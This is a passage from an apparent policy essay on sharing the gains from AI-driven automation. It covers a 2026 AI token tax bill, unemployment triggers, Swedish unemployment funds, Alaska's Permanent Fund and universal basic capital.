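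The most detailed bill is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, or on revenue, whichever raised more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would be 2 per cent of the value of tokens and 3 per cent of revenue while unemployment was 5 per cent or less, and would rise with unemployment. At the lowest rates, a company with $50 billion of revenue from AI and tokens worth $40 billion would pay $1.5 billion. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the money would go into a trust fund to create jobs in areas such as housing, childcare and education. Congress has not passed the bill.

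Representative Greg Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in The American Prospect that companies would struggle to hide their token use because they already count tokens to bill customers. The alternative tax on revenue would still apply to a company that changed how it counted them. A tax on sales to domestic customers is also harder to escape by moving abroad than a tax on profits, which companies can shift to a tax haven.

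The weak point of a benefit tied to the unemployment rate is that the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In a town of 1,000 adults where 570 have jobs and 30 are looking for one, unemployment is 5 per cent. If AI removes 60 jobs and all 60 people look for new ones, unemployment rises to 15 per cent. If 50 of them give up looking, it rises to only 7.3 per cent, and a benefit that starts at 10 per cent does not start. A benefit that had already started could end because people had given up looking for work.

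Anthropic suggests also watching how many people are in the labour force, what they earn and what share of national income goes to workers. A trigger based on labour's share would catch a fall in wages while most people stayed employed, as in the American figures for 2026. OpenAI's proposed measure, job losses caused by AI, is the easiest to manipulate because someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and employers facing a tax or bad publicity would have good reason to blame something else.

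### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, calling it a reasonable solution although it was not in his economic interest. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was committing an initial $200 million to research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's proposals in April included higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or lasting returns from AI, and possibly taxes on automated labour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has agreed with Senator Sanders that the public should own a stake in AI companies.

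None of these statements obliges the companies to pay anything. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes and public stakes that members of Congress had proposed. A 3 per cent tax would raise much less than mass unemployment would cost. Paying $20,000 a year to one million people would take $20 billion, and a 3 per cent tax would raise that much only if it applied to about $667 billion in revenue.

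### Can anyone bind the future winners?

Burman and colleagues accept that only a constitutional amendment could stop a later Congress from changing the tax rules. They take some comfort from a 1981 law that adjusts American tax brackets for inflation each year. By the time they wrote, Congress had changed the tax system many times since then but had kept the adjustment. Shiller, Ayres and Edlin also think it would be politically difficult to cut benefits that many people receive.

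However, the inflation adjustment saves money for millions of taxpayers every year, so they have reason to defend it. Nobody receives anything from a trigger that has not yet been reached, and its opponents could repeal it in a good year without anyone noticing a loss. An arrangement that pays a little from the start is safer. The August bill would create some jobs even at 5 per cent unemployment, and Anthropic's investment accounts would open before any crisis. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly have companies pay 1 per cent long before they earn a windfall, because early payments would make it harder to claim later that the contract was never serious.

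The winners may also become better at getting laws repealed as they grow richer. *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) warns of a loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy adopts policies that increase inequality. A law passed while AI companies had little political influence might have to survive after they gained much more.

A constitutional rule would be harder to remove. Amending the American constitution usually takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 states can block any change. But the same threshold makes the rule very hard to adopt, especially while many voters doubt the danger. It would also be hard to correct a mistake, such as a trigger tied to the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Constitutions can also protect the winners from redistribution. The Supreme Court struck down a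 federal income tax in 1895, and supporters didn't win an amendment allowing one until 1913.

Contracts don't need a majority to keep supporting them, and they still apply when a government changes or a company moves. But they bind only the companies that sign. A rival that refused could keep all its profits and invest them, although under O'Keefe and colleagues' rates a company that signed would give up little until it was earning more than almost any company in history. The parties can also agree to change a contract, so the public's protection depends on whether the body that receives the money is independent enough to refuse.

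Transferring assets avoids most of these problems, since a company that has already given away some of its shares cannot decide later to keep them. A government could still seize the shares, but it would be taking property from their owners, which courts and voters usually treat as more serious than cutting a benefit. But shares in a successful AI company are valuable now, whereas Bostrom's promise was attractive because it cost a company almost nothing to make.

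O'Keefe and colleagues mention an arrangement that combines the two. A company could give a non-profit bonds that turn into shares only if the company's profits reach windfall levels. The bonds would cost the company little while a windfall was unlikely, and the non-profit would already own the claim if one came. The gift becomes more expensive as the company looks more likely to succeed, so the companies most likely to reach windfall profits have the least time left to make it cheaply.

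## Could institutions keep everyone in one risk pool?

A contract can force the winners to keep paying after they no longer want to. Governments can also try to preserve the winners' willingness to pay by making sure safe and well-off people still depend on the same schemes as everyone else.

Some policies give the people who fund them a stake by pooling a risk. A surgeon and a cleaner who use the same hospitals both lose if the hospitals get worse, so both have a reason to pay for good ones. A monthly grant funded by a tax on billionaires pools no risk, because the billionaires will never need it. Such payments may be fair, and after class separation they may be the only help available, but they give the payers no stake in the scheme.

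### Rules against sorting people by risk

The simplest way to protect a risk pool is to forbid insurers to split it. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover. The House of Representatives approved it by 414 votes to 1. Few Americans had taken a genetic test at the time, so hardly anyone knew whether they would gain if insurers rewarded good genes.

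The law does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In a voluntary market like long-term care, banning insurers from using genetic information can lead to adverse selection. The economist Emily Oster and colleagues found that Americans who carried the mutation for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance.

Equal premiums have the same weakness. In the ten-worker example, $10,000 of cover costs $1,000 if all ten buy it, $1,400 if four of the seven safe workers leave and $2,400 if all seven do. In 1993, New York made insurers charge everyone in an area the same price for individual health policies but did not require anyone to buy one. Healthy people left, and the market shrank to a small fraction of its former size.

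The Affordable Care Act lets premiums vary with age, place and smoking but not with health. It originally fined people who went without insurance. Congress cut the fine to zero from 2019, and the market did not collapse, largely because federal subsidies limited what most customers paid. Subsidies can therefore partly replace a requirement to buy insurance, but most of the taxpayers who fund them get their own insurance outside this market.

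Governments can also restrict leaving the shared pool. Several Canadian provinces forbid private insurance for treatment that the public plan covers. Germany lets employees above an income threshold leave the statutory health funds, but makes it very hard for them to return after the age of 55. This stops people from paying low private premiums while young and rejoining when old. High earners can still leave for good, and about a tenth of Germans have private cover instead.

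### What voters want when they can buy their own

Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, model how support for a public service changes when people can also buy it privately. If people have logarithmic utility and care about the service a quarter as much as about everything else they consume, they want to spend a fifth of their income on it. When only the state provides the service, and everyone gets the same amount, people at every income want a 20 per cent tax.

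Private provision breaks this agreement. Someone on twice the average income gets 50 cents' worth of the service for each dollar of tax but a dollar's worth for each dollar spent privately, and so now wants no tax. Someone on half the average income gets two dollars' worth for each dollar of tax and still wants a 20 per cent tax.

How many people buy private cover depends on how much the state provides. The table applies the model to the same example.

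| Tax for the public service | Who adds private cover |
|---|---|
| 20% | People above the average income |
| 15% | People above 71% of the average |
| 10% | People above 44% of the average |

A government that lets a public service decline therefore pushes people who would have preferred a better public service into the private market. Busemeyer and Iversen also expect the well-off to keep supporting a cheap safety net, since no company insures against poverty, but to want the state to help only the poor and leave the rest to the market.

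Busemeyer and Iversen tested the model on 2006 surveys from up to 20 rich democracies. As they expected, rich and poor disagreed less about public provision where benefits went mainly to people on low incomes. The surveys cover a single year, so they can't show whether opinion changed as private markets grew. One Swedish study found that people who had used private alternatives wanted more privatisation, but other studies of Sweden and Spain found that public provision remained widely popular.

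### The Swedish unemployment funds

Sweden split a public unemployment insurance pool without help from private insurers. Cover above the low basic benefit is voluntary and comes from funds that mostly began in the trade unions. Until the end of 2006 the state paid most of the cost, and funds with few unemployed members subsidised funds with many. Nearly everyone in work paid about 100 kronor (€11) a month and got 40 per cent of it back in tax relief.

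The centre-right government that took office in Sweden after the September 2006 election ended the transfers between unemployment funds from January 2007, abolished the tax relief and added a large new charge. From July 2008 each fund had to pay the state a third of what its own unemployed members received in benefits. *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* (Kjellberg 2011) lists the fees for each fund. Later editions of *Växande avgiftsskillnader i a-kassan* (Kjellberg 2010), a study of the growing gaps between fees, continue the series.

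| Monthly fee for members in work, in kronor | December 2006 | January 2007 | December 2009 | January 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University graduates | 90 | 240 | 90 | 90 |
| Metalworkers | 93 | 339 | 384 | 96 |
| Hotel and restaurant workers | 97 | 361 | 430 | 140 |

The government hoped that unions would ask for smaller pay rises if their members had to pay more when high wages led to job losses. It also needed money for income tax cuts. Members' fees covered 12 per cent of unemployment benefits in 2006 and 59 per cent in 2007.

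During the financial crisis, the metalworkers' fee rose from 209 kronor in January 2009 to 384 in May because so many of them were losing their jobs. In July the graduates' fee fell to 90. At its peak, the hotel workers' fee was 5,160 kronor a year, while membership raised the after-tax benefit by at most about 5,350 kronor a month. On average, then, the cover paid for itself only for workers who expected to be unemployed for at least about one month a year.

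Membership of the unemployment insurance funds fell from 3.8 million to 3.3 million in two years, according to Eurofound's *Low unemployment leads to reduced insurance fees* (2008), and the share of the labour force with cover fell from 83 to 70 per cent. The hotel and restaurant fund lost more than a third of its members, and low-paid workers made up 60 per cent of all members lost in 2007 and 2008. Some leavers felt safe and others could not afford to stay. Landais and colleagues found that workers who dropped the cover when the price rose were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to become unemployed than workers who had never bought it. Union membership rose sharply in the crisis of the early 1990s, but fund coverage rose by less than one percentage point in 2009, because the price went up just as people began to need insurance.

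Additional insurance was divided along the same lines. Many unions offered members a top-up to the state-regulated benefit, but the metalworkers' union did not, and the building workers' union had to abolish its top-up because too many members were out of work. Berglund describes a longer-term shift in the same direction, with the state benefit shrinking and occupational and private schemes growing to supplement it.

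The reform did not restrain wages as intended. In 2010 metalworkers, office staff and graduate engineers in manufacturing won almost identical pay rises despite very different fees. Unemployment did not fall, and the finance ministry's own review in 2011 estimated that the net effect on employment was zero. A 2019 study that Kjellberg discusses found that wages were 1 to 5 per cent lower for each ten-percentage-point fall in fund coverage, but attributed this to weaker unions.

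In July 2013, a year before an election, the prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt, announced that the differentiated fees would end, and they did in January 2014. About 2.3 million workers, roughly two thirds of all fund members, then paid less, which helps to explain why the split did not last. Seven of the ten workers in the example gain when the pool divides, but most Swedish members could see a loss on their monthly bill, because state subsidies had kept fees at only 90 kronor even for the safest members before the split. The gains came through lower income tax, and a 2008 survey found that only half of people in work knew about the tax cut.

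Friedman and Iversen treat the reform, which they date to the early 1990s instead of 2007, as a case of solidarity breaking down once people know which jobs are at risk. The reversal suggests that solidarity can recover if the majority is paying for its loss. But the old pool did not return. The government did not restore the transfers between funds or the tax relief, and hotel workers still paid 55 per cent more than graduates. The hotel fund grew by 15 per cent in 2014, but all the funds together grew by only 1.3 per cent, and about 30 per cent of the labour force remained outside. The government had once planned to make membership compulsory. By then, compulsory membership would have meant charging 1.5 million voters for insurance they had chosen to do without, and the finance minister had called such a fee a penalty tax on starting work.

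### Benefits for everyone or only for the poor

A scheme can also lose the support of better-off people because it never covered them. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that, for this reason, countries that target benefits only at the poor end up redistributing less, which they called the paradox of redistribution. In the table's example, 100 people have an average income of $50,000. The targeted scheme uses a 2 per cent tax to pay $5,000 to each of the poorest 20, while the universal scheme uses a 20 per cent tax to pay $10,000 to everyone.

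| Person | Gain or loss under the targeted scheme | Gain or loss under the universal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 who earn $15,000 | +$4,700 | +$7,000 |
| One of 70 who earn $40,000 | −$800 | +$2,000 |
| One of 10 who earn $190,000 | −$3,800 | −$28,000 |

In this example, the poor get only a fifth of the universal budget, yet they do better because 90 people benefit from it now and so have a reason to vote for it. But a universal scheme pools risk only if it covers something that might happen to the people who pay for it, as pensions and health care do.

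Korpi and Palme found the pattern in 11 rich democracies in the 1980s, but they had no data on the political steps in their argument. *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"* (Gugushvili and Laenen, 2021) breaks the argument into seven links and reviews the research on each. Researchers who repeated the analysis with newer data concluded that the original evidence had always been rather weak and that the pattern had disappeared by the twenty-first century. Later studies that measured universalism differently found the pattern again.

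Support for redistribution seems to be lower where benefits are more narrowly targeted, but Gugushvili and Laenen find little evidence for Korpi and Palme's explanation that universal benefits create an alliance between the middle and working classes. Rich and poor people disagree roughly as much in universal welfare states as in others. Pensions and health care are popular in every kind of welfare state, as the insurance motive predicts.

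In the United States, too, universal programmes have not always been safer from cuts than targeted ones. When the Reagan administration cut spending in the 1980s, most targeted programmes fared much better than universal ones such as unemployment insurance. The policy analyst Robert Greenstein concluded in 1991 that targeted programmes can win support if they include working families, serve groups such as children and pregnant women, and do not give cash to adults who could work. These conditions closely match the deservingness heuristic. A programme for people displaced by AI would fit them poorly, because most of those people would be adults who could work and needed cash.

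Busemeyer and Iversen think the paradox depends on the state being the only provider. Where good private cover exists, an expensive universal scheme divides the classes. On this view, a government that wants everyone in one pool has to control the private market as well as make the benefit universal.

### Owning the machines together

If AI removes most people's wages, wage contributions cannot fund a risk pool, so the income to share will come from capital. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over that capital.

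| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | They elect the politicians who tax companies and pay the income |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen holds shares, votes and receives dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen can also shut down some machines |

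The kill switch sounds far-fetched, and Trammell and Ho mention the immense risks of building one badly. They include it because workers would lose the power to stop production by striking, and a switch would give its owners the power to stop it.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out shares instead of a basic income, even though people could in principle use that income to buy shares: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may give a few people too much political power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply. The state may also have to limit sales. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, but many people sold them cheaply and ownership soon became concentrated.

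None of these schemes pools the risk of losing a job. If a fund pays $10,000 to each of 100 people, and 40 of them have lost their jobs to AI, a worker who still earns $40,000 has $50,000 and a displaced worker has $10,000. Paying the same $1 million only to displaced workers would give each of them $25,000. But shares in AI companies insure a country as a whole, because they are worth most if income moves from wages to profits. Workers who feel safe also gain from holding the shares, so their support for the fund does not depend on fear or sympathy.

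*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares ownership with income support in a simulated economy. Taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income left it almost unchanged. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and they differ for a country like Britain, where foreigners own most of the AI. A wealth tax on residents does not reach profits that leave the country, so Wossnig favours taxing AI revenue where companies earn it. A public fund that bought foreign shares could also bring some of the profits home.

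### Does Alaska's dividend create a common interest?

Alaska has run the longest test of a shared stake. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians cannot spend the fund's principal, but since 1982 its earnings have paid for a yearly dividend, split equally among nearly all residents, including children. The first dividend was $1,000 per person.

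People strongly defend the dividend. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters said no when the state asked whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation.

That support did not protect the size of the dividend. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, reducing it to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators could ignore the formula in the law and set the dividend each year like any other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 by promising larger dividends, then cut the state university's funding so sharply that opponents tried to remove him from office. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first, but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

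Alaskans share the fund but have different interests in how the state uses it. The state has had no income tax since 1980, and cutting the dividend is the main alternative to bringing one back. If each dividend fell by $1,000, a family of four on $40,000 would lose $4,000, or 10 per cent of its income. A 3 per cent income tax would cost it $1,200, so it should prefer the tax. A family of four on $200,000 would also lose $4,000 in dividends but would pay $6,000 in tax, so it should prefer the cut.

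A shared stake therefore gave Alaskans a common interest in the fund's survival, but also led them to fight over the dividend. The constitution protects the principal, and nobody has spent it. The dividend, which is set by ordinary law, has shrunk. The dividend has always supplemented wages. If a fund's payments had to replace wages, arguments about their size would probably be much fiercer.

The American proposals of 2026 range from ownership to compensation. Senator Sanders's fund would hold half of the AI companies' stock. If the companies were worth $4 trillion and the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $235 a year. The payment would approach Alaska's dividend only if the companies became several times more valuable.

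Other proposals would help only workers who lose out. Wossnig lists a "Token Tax" from Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, to pay for an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers. These funds would insure workers against AI without requiring them to contribute, which makes the funds easy to support, as the polls on AI wealth funds also suggest. But workers who turn out to be safe would have little reason to defend a fund they had not paid into if companies sought to abolish it.

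A small version of universal basic capital already exists. The 2025 federal tax law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an account that tracks American shares. At 5 per cent annual growth, the $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Families and employers can add money, so children of well-off parents will end up with much more, and the accounts may do little to create a common interest.

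### Schools, barracks and lotteries

Friedman and Iversen argue that mixed schools and neighbourhoods help people see themselves as members of one national pool. Mixing has to work by changing sympathy or beliefs about risk, because it does not change the risks, and sitting next to a cleaner's son at school does not make a surgeon's daughter more likely to lose her job later.

The best evidence that institutions can keep everyone in one risk pool comes from Delhi, where the government made private schools admit poor children. The economist Gautam Rao found that rich pupils with poor classmates became more generous, more egalitarian and less likely to discriminate against poor children. The pupils had spent years together, and brief contact can have the opposite effect. The political scientist Melissa Sands had canvassers in affluent places ask passers-by to sign a petition for a tax on millionaires.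 People were less likely to sign when an actor who looked poor stood nearby.

National service mixes adults, usually for a year or so. Spain used to assign conscripts to regions by lottery, and Manuel Bagues and Christopher Roth found that men who served away from home felt more sympathy for people from the region where they had served. In Norway, Henning Finseraas and Andreas Kotsadam studied recruits randomly assigned to rooms. Those who shared a room with someone from an ethnic minority thought better of minorities' work ethic, but were no more willing to give immigrants equal rights to welfare benefits. Sympathy from shared service may therefore not be enough to sustain redistribution.

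Selection by lottery pools risk. If a city fills its schools by lottery, all parents face the same chance of the worst school, so each has a selfish reason to want it improved. The lottery puts parents behind a real veil of ignorance, so it works even on those who would never agree to imagine one. America's draft lottery for Vietnam likewise gave men of the same age equal odds, although college students could postpone their service until 1971.

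As with insurance, the effect depends on whether people can leave. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools by including the suburbs, because nobody had shown that the suburban districts had discriminated. Parents with enough money could therefore avoid the city's plan by moving a few miles. A school lottery with the same boundary would pool the risk only among families who could not afford to move.
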